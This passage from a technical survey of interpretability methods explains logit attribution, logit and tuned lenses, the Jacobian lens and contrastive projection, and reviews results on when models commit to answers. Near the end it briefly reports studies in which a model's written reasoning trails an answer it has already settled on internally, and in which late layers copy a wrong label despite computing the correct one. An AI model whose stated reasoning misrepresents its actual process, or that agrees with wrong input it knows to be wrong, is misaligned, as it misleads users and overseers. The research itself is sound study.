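A layer can also contribute in opposite directions through different features of the answers, as in the *verify* and *assume* example from He and colleagues. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's unembedding vectors. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. The unembedding vector of token $t$ becomes

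$$w_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i} f_i + r_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average unembedding vector, $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{t,i}$ is the amount of that feature in the token, and $r_t$ is what the features fail to capture. In the example, the dictionary had 65,536 features and each token used at most 256. When one token's vector is subtracted from another's, $\mu$ cancels. Feature $i$ then contributes

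$$(z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})\,(f_i \cdot \tilde{c}_\ell)$$

through layer $\ell$, where $\tilde{c}_\ell$ is the layer's update after the gain and the fixed divisor. The feature contributions and the leftover term add up to the layer's ordinary DLA value.

The verifying and checking features contribute +3.5, but the final layer's value is only +0.7, so everything else in the layer must add up to about -2.8. Counting the layer as a single term gives a boosting total of 0.7 and a suppressing total of zero, while counting by feature gives totals of at least 3.5 and 2.8.

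The example uses one prompt, and its feature figures depend on the dictionary. He et al. note that two dictionaries can reconstruct the same score but divide it differently. When they removed a single feature direction from the final state in Qwen3.5-2B, the model in the example, the margin typically fell by 1.34 times the feature's contribution, mainly because the directions overlap and removing one also removes part of others. In Ministral-3-8B the factor was 0.96. The +3.5 therefore comes from one reasonable way of dividing the layer's contribution, whereas the +0.7 doesn't depend on the dictionary.

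### Averages hide changes of sign

A layer that contributes +1 on one prompt and -1 on another has an average contribution of zero, just like a layer that never contributes. Researchers can reduce this problem by totalling boosting and suppression separately for each prompt before averaging. In this example, that gives 0.5 for boosting and 0.5 for suppression, instead of zero for both.

Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's contributions over all images of a digit, then summed the positive and negative averages separately. Their gross totals are therefore lower bounds on the average gross total for individual images.

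When Kramár and colleagues searched for important components, they averaged the absolute size of each component's effect over prompts, because they found that effects of opposite sign often cancelled out. Overlooking an important component is the serious mistake in such a search. The researchers didn't measure how much using absolute sizes improved their results. Absolute sizes don't show whether a component usually boosts or suppresses an answer, so a study of suppression would also need the signed average or the proportion of prompts with each sign.

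If the sign of a contribution depends on a known property of the prompt, it is better to average the cases separately. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that places digits in a grid. Some of the model's attention heads lower the logit of a digit in columns that already contain it and raise the logits of absent digits. The paper averages a head's contributions separately for present and absent digits, because pooling them would have made a head with a clear function look weak.

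Cancellation across prompts can also be useful. Suppose that a layer always favours the letter "A" in a multiple-choice test. If we measure the margin of the correct letter over a wrong one, the layer boosts the correct answer when that answer is "A" and suppresses it when the rival is "A". The two effects average out over a balanced set of questions, so the average is suitable for studying knowledge of the subject but hides the letter bias.

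### Measuring an update against the answer direction

Totals start from contributions in nats, but papers also describe layer updates by their lengths and angles. These measures follow from splitting an update $c$ into a part along the answer direction $u$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$c = \frac{u \cdot c}{|u|^2}\,u + c_\perp$$

The signed length of the first part is $u \cdot c / |u|$. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of this part and the remainder add up to the squared length of the update.

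The next table lists invented lengths for three layers of the A/B model. The answer direction has length 2 and the final divisor is 5, so the contributions match those used earlier. For example, layer 2 contributes $3 \times 2 / 5 = 1.2$.

| Measure | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of the update | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Signed length along the answer direction | +3 | -1.5 | +2.25 |
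| Length of the orthogonal remainder | 9.5 | 2.0 | 22.4 |
| Contribution to the margin (nats) | +1.2 | -0.6 | +0.9 |
| Cosine with the answer direction | +0.30 | -0.60 | +0.10 |
| Share of the squared length | 9% | 36% | 1% |

Layer 2 contributes the most to the margin, layer 3 aligns most closely with the answer direction, though in the opposite direction, and layer 4 changes the residual stream the most.

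Of these measures, only the contribution in nats adds up to the margin. It doesn't measure how much else the layer wrote, and it depends on the length of $u$, so the same alignment gives a larger number for two tokens whose unembedding vectors are far apart. The signed length along the answer direction doesn't depend on the length of $u$. It still adds up across layers for a given pair of answers, but it is in residual-stream units, and converting it to a change in log-odds requires both $|u|$ and the divisor.

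The cosine, $u \cdot c / (|u||c|)$, ignores the size of the update, so a tiny update can have a cosine of 1. The share of the update's squared length that lies along $c$ is the square of the cosine, so it ignores the sign as well. Small values are normal for both. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a randomly oriented update would on average have 1/768 of its squared length, about 0.13%, along any given direction. A share of 1% is well above this random average.

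The cosine also depends on whether the final normalisation's gain is included in the answer direction or in the update. The choice doesn't change the dot product, but it changes the lengths of the two vectors. Papers that compare cosines therefore need to specify which vector includes the gain.

All four measures ignore the orthogonal remainder except as part of the update's length. The remainder changes the divisor, but it can also affect other tokens' logits, and later layers can read it. One of Oskin's tests gives an idea of how much it matters to later layers. When he described what a component in the middle of the model wrote by its direct effect on token logits, the description had a correlation of only -0.02 with what the next component in the chain responded to. When he described both in terms of the states that different tokens typically produce at the later component's own layer,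 the correlation rose to 0.28.

### Measuring an update against the residual stream

Other studies compare a layer's update with the residual stream that the layer received, and don't involve any particular answer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine

$$\cos(a_\ell + m_\ell,\; h_{\ell-1})$$

for every layer. They interpret a value near zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing existing features, and a positive value as strengthening them. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and they repeated the measurement on other Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models.

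In the 70B model, the cosine began near zero, was mostly positive for a while, and then stayed largely negative until around the middle layers, where it turned sharply positive. The other models showed a similar pattern. The length of the 70B model's updates relative to the stream dropped at about the same depth, then rose again in the last few layers. Qwen 3 32B was an exception on this second measure because its early layers changed the stream less than its late ones.

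Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the model mostly refines its current prediction. Skipping a layer in that half had little effect on later layers or on predictions at later positions in the text, but it changed the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. A layer that only refines the prediction can therefore still affect the answer margin considerably.

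Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, averaged the cosines for whole layers, attention and MLPs, and defined the effective depth as the point where this average goes from negative to positive. They tested 12 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 and versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), GSM8K and competition mathematics (AIME24).

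In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the change came between 56% and 75% of the way through the layers. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, at 43%, though the same model was at 61% on the other two tasks. The change didn't come consistently later in larger models, in reasoning models or on harder tasks. Hu and colleagues also tried two definitions based on the logit lens, which usually gave later depths. Under one of them, the change in a 1.5-billion-parameter model came at 7% on GSM8K and 89% on AIME24. They acknowledge that the measures are simple and somewhat unstable. The general pattern seems to hold for these model families, but the exact depth depends on the definition.

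### Erasing a feature and suppressing an answer

A layer can boost an answer even when its update has a negative cosine with the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the first along the answer direction for A over B and the second along an unrelated feature, such as the topic of the text. If the stream is $(-2, 4)$, B is ahead. An update of $(1, -3)$ has a cosine of -0.99 with the stream, which counts as almost pure erasure, yet it boosts A because its first coordinate is positive. An update of $(-1, 1)$ has a cosine of +0.95, which counts as strengthening, but it suppresses A because its first coordinate is negative.

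Even erasing something along the answer direction can help A if the stream favours B, because removing B's advantage moves the margin towards A. The residual cosine also leaves out the rival answer, which suppression depends on.

Csordás and colleagues mention two other limits. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a cosine may not correspond to any one feature. And if a layer erases an old feature while writing a new one, the new one won't show up in the cosine. Oskin's results also suggest that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the state it receives, whatever token the model is about to predict. Much of the residual cosine may reflect this general processing.

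Erasure raises both the boosting and suppressing totals when a later layer removes something that contributed to the margin. If an early layer writes +1 along the answer direction and a later one removes it, each total rises by 1, but the final margin is unchanged. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer, where several heads in layer 2 largely removed what one head in layer 0 had written to the residual stream. For the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 text samples, the DLA contributions of the early head and the later heads had a correlation of -0.70, and the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average. Someone reading only the totals could mistake this for a contest between heads that favour different answers, when the later heads were removing information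 that was no longer needed.

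## Reading a prediction at intermediate layers

DLA gives each layer's share of the final margin, but researchers often also want to know which answer the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. The logit lens is the oldest tool for this, and people still use it alongside several corrected versions.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It decodes an intermediate state as if it were the final one. For the margin of A over B after layer $\ell$, this gives

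$$M^{\text{lens}}_\ell = \frac{u \cdot h_\ell}{\sigma(h_\ell)} + k$$

with the same answer direction $u$ and bias constant $k$ as in DLA. The divisor is different, because it comes from the intermediate state and not from the final one. Researchers usually present the readings as a heatmap of layers against token positions. As Lincroft and colleagues describe it, each cell holds the most probable token and one number, such as its probability or rank.

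*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the readings in GPT-2 converged fairly steadily on the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, illustrates the typical pattern with a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6, then climb to first place.

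Using the lens amounts to setting every later update to zero. The result is meaningful only if the intermediate state is already in a form that the unembedding can decode. This is plausible because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, but training doesn't require it.

The lens fails in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation. Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged its predictions over many positions and compared this average with that of the model's final predictions. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when distributions match, was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of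 GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

This bias can favour one of the two answers, so it doesn't cancel in the margin between them. Suppose the lens puts *Paris* 2 nats above *Rome* at layer 10 on ordinary text. A 2-nat lead for *Paris* on the Colosseum prompt would then be no evidence that the prompt itself favours *Paris*. Subtracting that layer's average margin on ordinary text would help, but it wouldn't correct for features that the model stores differently at different depths.

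### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The later updates are not zero on average, so dropping them removes a constant on which the unembedding may rely. The directions in which the stream varies also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

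The model stays frozen during training. The correction initially changes nothing, and training adjusts it to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that are missing from the model.

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's states. They found that these directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too, so the lens relies at least partly on features that the model uses.

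The tuned lens's correction makes margins harder to compare across layers. It replaces the answer direction $u$ with $A_\ell^{\top}u$ and adds a constant, both of which differ at every layer. When the tuned-lens margin changes between layers 19 and 20, part of the change may come from the difference in corrections rather than from what layer 20 added to the residual stream.

### Lenses in recent research

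Both lenses are still used. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text, and uses the logit lens to find when they commit to an intermediate value. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies the tuned lens at every layer to questions with an unstated middle step, because the entity from that step shows up most strongly at different layers for different questions and models.

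*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) comes closest to measuring an answer margin. It takes the average tuned-lens log-probability of the labels that apply to a text and subtracts the average for those that don't. The softmax sum cancels in the subtraction, as it does for a pair of answers. The paper warns that its readings show what information is available but don't identify the computation behind the model's own output. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose a script, restricts the logit lens to the last ten layers and likewise treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

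The layer at which an answer seems to appear can depend on the lens, so any claim about that layer needs to name the lens used. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, the raw lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned linear lens. In one example, the raw lens showed the relevant processing only from layer 9, while the tuned lens showed it six layers earlier.

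The tuned lens sometimes does worse than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) trained a tuned lens on the image tokens of four vision-language models. It beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one model and did worse on the other three. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer at which adding a vector would best change a model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens picked the best layer, or nearly so, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. In a Qwen model, however, the tuned lens removed an artefact at the last layer, which raised the paper's decoding score for geography questions there from 0.002 to 0.576.

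A state can also affect the answer without being readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task when an experimenter adds them to the stream. Many of them worked even though the logit lens couldn't decode the right answer from them, and a tuned lens made the answer slightly less readable in four of six models. That tuned lens could only rescale individual coordinates, not rotate the vector, so it is a poor test of whether the answer is present in rotated form, although the paper presents this restriction as strengthening the negative result.

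In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed another correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the state would change the final state at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix replaces $A_\ell$, with no added vector. It describes the state's average effect on the output, whereas the tuned lens learns the correction that best predicts the output.

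The researchers compared the three lenses on prompts with a known intermediate step, such as an entity the model has to identify to reach its answer. The Jacobian lens found the intermediate step most reliably. The tuned lens was least reliable because it tended to show the final output instead. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the output about twice as much on multi-step questions. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

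They also found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens got its advantage from the added vector alone, and its matrix did almost nothing. That vector is the same for every prompt, so an early tuned-lens margin can look like a preference for an answer when it mostly reflects which tokens are common.

The evidence on the Jacobian lens is mixed. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that it performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicates the Anthropic paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and favors the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. At the final layer, both lenses return the model's output, so *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses both on conversations between AI agents, leaves that layer out of its analysis.

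### Why a change in lens margin is not a layer's contribution

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, introduces direct logit attribution (DLA) right after the logit lens, as the same projection applied to one layer's output. Without normalisation, a layer's contribution under DLA would equal the lens margin after the layer minus the margin before it. But the two generally differ, because the lens divides each state by that state's own size, while DLA divides everything by the size of the final state.

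In the A/B example, the running DLA margin was +0.7 after layer 2, +0.1 after layer 3 and +1.0 at the end. Let the root-mean-square size of the stream at those points be 2, 2.5 and 4. (The table of update lengths used a final divisor of 5, but only the ratios matter here.)

| Point in the model | Running DLA margin | Size of the stream | Lens margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After layer 2 | +0.7 | 2 | +1.40 |
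| After layer 3 | +0.1 | 2.5 | +0.16 |
| After layer 4 | +1.0 | 4 | +1.00 |

By the lens, layer 3 costs A 1.24 nats. By DLA, it costs 0.6. The difference has two sources, which become visible when the change in lens margin is written out:

$$M^{\text{lens}}_\ell - M^{\text{lens}}_{\ell-1} = \frac{u \cdot c_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} + u \cdot h_{\ell-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_\ell} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{\ell-1}}\right)$$

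The first term is what the layer wrote along the answer direction, divided by the current size of the stream. For layer 3 it is -2.4 / 2.5, or -0.96. DLA divides the same -2.4 by 4. The second term comes from rescaling what earlier layers had written. They had given A a lead of 2.8, and the growth in the stream's size from 2 to 2.5 reduced the rescaled lead by 0.28.

The second term can be the whole effect. If layer 3 had written only an update at right angles to the answer direction, like the long one mentioned earlier, with the same growth in size, the lens margin would have fallen from 1.40 to 1.12. DLA and the change in lens margin can also have opposite signs. If layer 3 had written +0.2 in favour of A with the same growth in size, its DLA would have been a small boost of 0.05 nats, but the lens margin would still have fallen to 1.20.

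If the model has no bias constant, the lens margin and the running DLA margin differ only by a positive factor, so they always have the same sign, and either can show which layer puts A ahead. The size of a layer's boost or suppression should come from DLA if the aim is to explain the final margin.

Some studies also change the normalisation from layer to layer. Datta and colleagues, in their work on counting letters, read the stream just before each attention component and each MLP, using that component's own normalisation. Each normalisation has its own learned gain, so the margin can change between two readings even if the stream stays the same. Their curves are therefore not directly comparable with ones that use the final normalisation throughout.

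### Probabilities and log-probabilities

A lens reading can be a logit, a log-probability or a probability, and the unit affects which layers look important. The next table shows an invented model with two answers, A and B. The margin of A over B starts at -5 nats, and each of four layers raises it by 2 nats. The stream's size stays constant to keep the comparison simple.

| Layer | Margin afterwards | Change in margin | Change in A's log-probability | Change in A's probability |
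|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | -3 | +2 | +1.96 | +4 points |
| 2 | -1 | +2 | +1.74 | +22 points |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | +1.00 | +46 points |
| 4 | +3 | +2 | +0.26 | +22 points |

All four layers change the odds by the same factor. The early layers raise A's log-probability the most, because it can't rise above zero and levels off once A is likely. A's probability rises most at the layer that acts while the two answers are close.

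Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, propose scoring a component by the increase in log-probability. If $x$ is the stream before the component and $v$ is what the component adds, the score for token $A$ is

$$\ln p_A(x+v) - \ln p_A(x)$$

with both probabilities decoded directly from the intermediate state. The same formula works for an attention part, an MLP or one neuron. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the softmax sums and leaves the change in lens margin, so for a pair of answers this method is the subtraction described above.

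Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on sentences that called for facts such as a capital or a colour. They used it to pick ten MLP neurons per sentence, set those neurons to zero and reran the model. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the right token fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. It fell to 10.0% when they ranked neurons by the increase in probability instead, and to 10.8% with a score they liken to DLA. The differences between the three scores are small, and the DLA-like score used the log-probability from decoding the neuron's output on its own, which is not the same as the neuron's term in a margin.

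To explain why the rankings differ, they moved in 60 equal steps from the residual stream at the start of Llama-7B to the residual stream at the end. The right token's log-probability rose almost linearly over the first 40 steps, whereas its probability rose mostly over the last 20. Consistent with this, ranking by probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while ranking by log-probability selected them from layers 17 to 31. A finding that facts emerge in the last few layers may therefore partly reflect the choice to measure probability.

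Log-probability scores add up only approximately. For capitals in Llama-7B, the scores of whole MLP layers sum to 4.30, but those of their individual neurons sum to 5.1. Fine splits also bring heavy cancellation. The positive neuron scores total 77.6, so the rest must total about -72.5.

### IG-Lens

IG-Lens, the method by Nguyen mentioned earlier, splits a token's probability among layers so that the parts add up exactly. Its starting point is integrated gradients, a technique that follows a path between two inputs and adds up how sensitive the output is at each point along the way. The researcher chooses some layers, and the path runs in straight lines through their states, from a baseline vector to the final state. Nguyen's baseline is the average state over the positions in the text. If $f(h)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives the token for state $h$, the credit for the $j$-th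 chosen layer is

$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + a(h_j - h_{j-1})\big) \cdot (h_j - h_{j-1})\, da = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1})$$

The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The credits form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate probability is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the final probability minus the baseline probability.

The right-hand side contains no gradient. Nguyen's default estimator divides each segment into small steps and adds up the observed changes in probability. The total is the same for any number of steps, so in practice IG-Lens subtracts successive logit-lens probabilities. The additivity would hold for any quantity read at successive layers, and the method also has the logit lens's problems in early layers.

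The table expands the earlier Hanoi example, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct writes "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The layer 16 values in the first two rows follow from the row totals.

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | -0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
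| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

Nguyen labels the first column as layer 12, but it covers everything between the baseline and that layer. If Nguyen had also chosen layer 6, some of the 0.959 could have moved to it. Nguyen acknowledges that the credits depend on which layers are chosen. Choosing every layer removes the ambiguity about which layers share a credit.

The row for "capital" also shows that the probability scale can hide large changes. At layer 14 the probability falls from about 0.99 to 0.91, a loss of only 0.081. In log-odds against all other tokens combined, this is a drop of about 2.5 nats, one of the larger changes in the row. Layer 15 then almost completely reverses it.

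Nguyen has checked the arithmetic but has not yet tested whether the credits predict causal effects. The proposed test is to ablate the layer where, according to the method, a token's probability emerges, and see whether this lowers the probability more than ablating other layers. Nguyen also mistakenly recommends DLA for measuring a layer's total causal effect. Like IG-Lens, DLA leaves out effects through later layers.

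There is little need for IG-Lens when comparing two answers. The softmax sum it works around cancels in the margin between them, so ordinary DLA terms already add up to that margin.

### What a single logit leaves out

Attributing a single answer's logit also avoids the softmax, but it has a drawback that Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) encountered in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method is meant to capture the indirect effects that DLA misses. It propagates the target token's unembedding vector backwards through the layers, using linear approximations of the attention and MLP computations. At each layer, the dot product of the resulting vector with a component's output estimates that component's contribution to the logit, including its effects through later layers. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass to cover all the components.

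Jantsch and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching results for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the two-name task used by Wang and colleagues. The correlation between the two measures was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rankings agreed much less across all heads (a rank correlation of 0.39), which Jantsch and colleagues attributed to about 900 heads having almost no effect.

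They concede that measuring effects on logits rather than probabilities misses some suppressive mechanisms. A head that lowers *John*'s logit and leaves *Mary*'s unchanged makes *Mary* more probable, but it contributes nothing to *Mary*'s logit. A head that lowers *Mary*'s own logit would still appear, with a negative score. When they restored the top-ranked components to an ablated model, the correct name's probability rose well above its normal level, then declined as opposing components returned. They attribute this partly to effects on competing logits that their scores did not capture.

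Jantsch and colleagues suggest changing the target vector as one way to include inhibition. A natural choice is the answer direction, which is the vector for *Mary* minus the vector for *John*. Each backward step is linear in the target, so starting from this difference would take no more computation and would count the suppression of *John* as a boost for *Mary*. They did not test this version.

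### Comparing two prompts

The methods so far compare two answers to one prompt. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compares two prompts instead. It runs the model on both, subtracts the second prompt's residual stream from the first's at the same layer and position, and multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring tokens show what the first prompt adds relative to the second, and the lowest-scoring ones show the reverse.

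Tuomi's main example contrasts "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. At intermediate layers, the ordinary logit lens gives generic words like "not" and "more" for both prompts. Subtraction removes these shared predictions. From layer 8 onwards, the difference gives words such as "fried" and "crispy" on one side, and later layers show "grooming" and "Paw" on the other.

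The method can also compare a fixed pair of answers. The dot product $u \cdot (h_{\text{hot}} - h_{\text{cold}})$ measures how much more the first prompt favours A over B than the second does, before normalisation. Tuomi skips the final normalisation after finding that it barely changed the top tokens. This is reasonable for listing top tokens, but the sizes of the dot products are not comparable across layers because the stream grows with depth. The two prompts may also have streams of different sizes, and then the raw difference doesn't equal the difference between their lens margins.

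The result depends heavily on how well the prompts match. Changing "The" to "the" at the start of only one prompt moved the highest-ranked food word from rank 3 to rank 12 at layer 20, because Phi-2 gives the first token an extremely large vector. The word at the reading position should match as well. When one prompt ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", suffixes such as "ly" and "ed" obscured the intended contrast between a novel and a lecture.

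The reading also depends on which word the model predicts next. The model predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", and the difference between them gives words about places and money. One token later, the predicted words differ, and the method returns the names of cities and currencies. The reading therefore reflects first the relation named in the prompt, then the answer.

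Tuomi followed up the hot-dog example with interventions. The difference between the prompts had components for edibility, being a pet and temperature, all of similar size. Tuomi added these to the cold-dog run at layer 20 and measured food's share of the combined probability of food and animal words. Adding edibility alone raised the share from zero to 0.03, and reducing petness alone raised it to 0.01. Doing both raised it to 0.98. Temperature had no effect, although it was clearly readable with the method. This is only one pair of prompts in one model, but it directly shows that information can be readable without affecting the prediction.

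Hidden states can also contain information that is hard to read from the top predicted words. The food meaning was readable as "fried" at the word "dog" in Phi-2, but the best food word ranked only 60th in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A classifier trained on the hidden states still separated the two meanings almost perfectly in both models.

The specific words that top the list are also unreliable. Tuomi read four contrasts, such as hot against cold, in five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. The top ten words had an average overlap of 0.08 between copies, where 1 means identical lists. But when Tuomi chose words for each side in advance and measured the margin between them, it had the expected sign in all 20 cases. A margin between answers chosen in advance is therefore better evidence than the words that top the list. Tuomi hand-picked the contrasts and selected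 the published examples from several hundred readings, so it is unknown how often the method gives a clear result on other prompts.

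## Observed layer profiles in question answering

Researchers have used the logit lens to follow competing answers through the layers of question-answering models, and two patterns recur. In the first, the eventual answer abruptly becomes the highest-scoring one somewhere past the middle of the model. In the second, the correct answer seems to be available midway, but its score falls relative to competing answers in the last layers.

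### Abrupt commitment

The clearest jumps come from multiple-choice tests. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 100 questions from each of four datasets to four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining several facts, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions. Each question had four options, and the prompt ended just before the answer letter. At every layer, the researchers ranked the letters A to D by their logit-lens scores, then averaged the rank of the letter the model finally chose. Random ordering would give an average of 2.5. They call the layer where this average rank improves most the Hard Decision Layer.

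The rescaling that distorts the size of lens margins does no harm here, because ranks only record which letter is ahead.

| Model and dataset | Hard Decision Layer | Average rank of the eventual answer, just before and at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 2.42, 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 2.22, 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
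| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 2.54, 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 18 of 32 | 2.72, 1.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 2.11, 1.58 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 2.45, 1.73 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 1.97, 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The name "Hard Decision Layer" fits only Qwen well. At layer 25, Qwen's eventual answer almost always ranks first, whatever the dataset. Llama's eventual answer on MMLU-Pro still has an average rank of 1.97 at the Hard Decision Layer, so a different letter is ahead on many questions. In the remaining layers, Llama gains 14 to 17 points of accuracy on every dataset but SuperGPQA, where its accuracy falls from 0.41 to 0.32. That fall is a net loss of nine questions out of 100, some of which could be chance. Vaithinathan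 Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove those layers, which make up 44% of Llama, but by their own figures this would lose the gains on the other datasets.

The paper describes its accuracy figures both as averages over all layers on either side of the jump and as values at the adjacent layers. Averages would make a gradual change look sharper than it was. The definition also guarantees that every model has a Hard Decision Layer. The eventual answer ranks first at the last layer by construction, so its average rank has to fall to 1 by then, and one layer will always show the largest drop.

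The Hard Decision Layer is mostly the same across datasets, which its definition doesn't guarantee. Qwen and Mistral each have the same layer on all four datasets. Llama and Granite each have the same layer on three datasets, but on SuperGPQA it is five layers later in Llama and one layer later in Granite. The layer also stayed the same in Qwen and Llama when the questions had three or five options. Light fine-tuning on 8,000 to 10,000 examples moved it only for Llama on SuperGPQA, from layer 23 to the usual 18. Since the layer depends so little on the subject, these results suggest that the jump has more to do with the multiple-choice format than with any one kind of knowledge, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also think.

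In their results, the winning letter was more stable after the jump than the losing ones. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, had found something similar in ordinary text. They ran the 48-layer GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news articles. For each prediction, they recorded the layer after which the token in each of the top five places stopped changing. On average, the places settled in order, from first to fifth.

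Individual predictions follow this order only weakly. Lioubashevski and colleagues measured the tendency with a strict version of Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1 and here counts ties as disagreements. It averaged 0.187, meaning about 59% of pairs of places settled in the expected order. An untrained copy of the model with random weights scored 0.082, or about 54%. They conclude that the order is inherent to the transformer architecture. The spacing of the scores may be a simpler contributing cause. The gaps between the very highest scores tend to be wider than those further down, so a small update is more likely to swap fourth and fifth place than to change first place.

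For answer margins, the strongest rival at an intermediate layer is often not the final runner-up, even when the winner has already settled. When GPT2-XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer.

A model that writes out its reasoning may commit to an answer well before stating it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven benchmarks and read the lens probability of the correct answer after each reasoning step. They counted a model as committed when this probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. On average, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter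 DeepSeek-R1 model on MMLU-Pro. In 58% of the mismatches they classified, the probability barely changed during the step, which usually meant that the model had already settled on the answer and was still writing out its reasoning. Since Li and colleagues tracked only the correct answer, their measure misses early commitment to a wrong one.

### Correct answers that lose ground late

The idea that late layers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one goes back at least to *Overthinking the Truth* by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). They gave models classification tasks with falsely labelled examples in the prompt. According to Pandey's summary in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the intermediate layers computed the correct answer, and attention heads in late layers then copied the wrong label.

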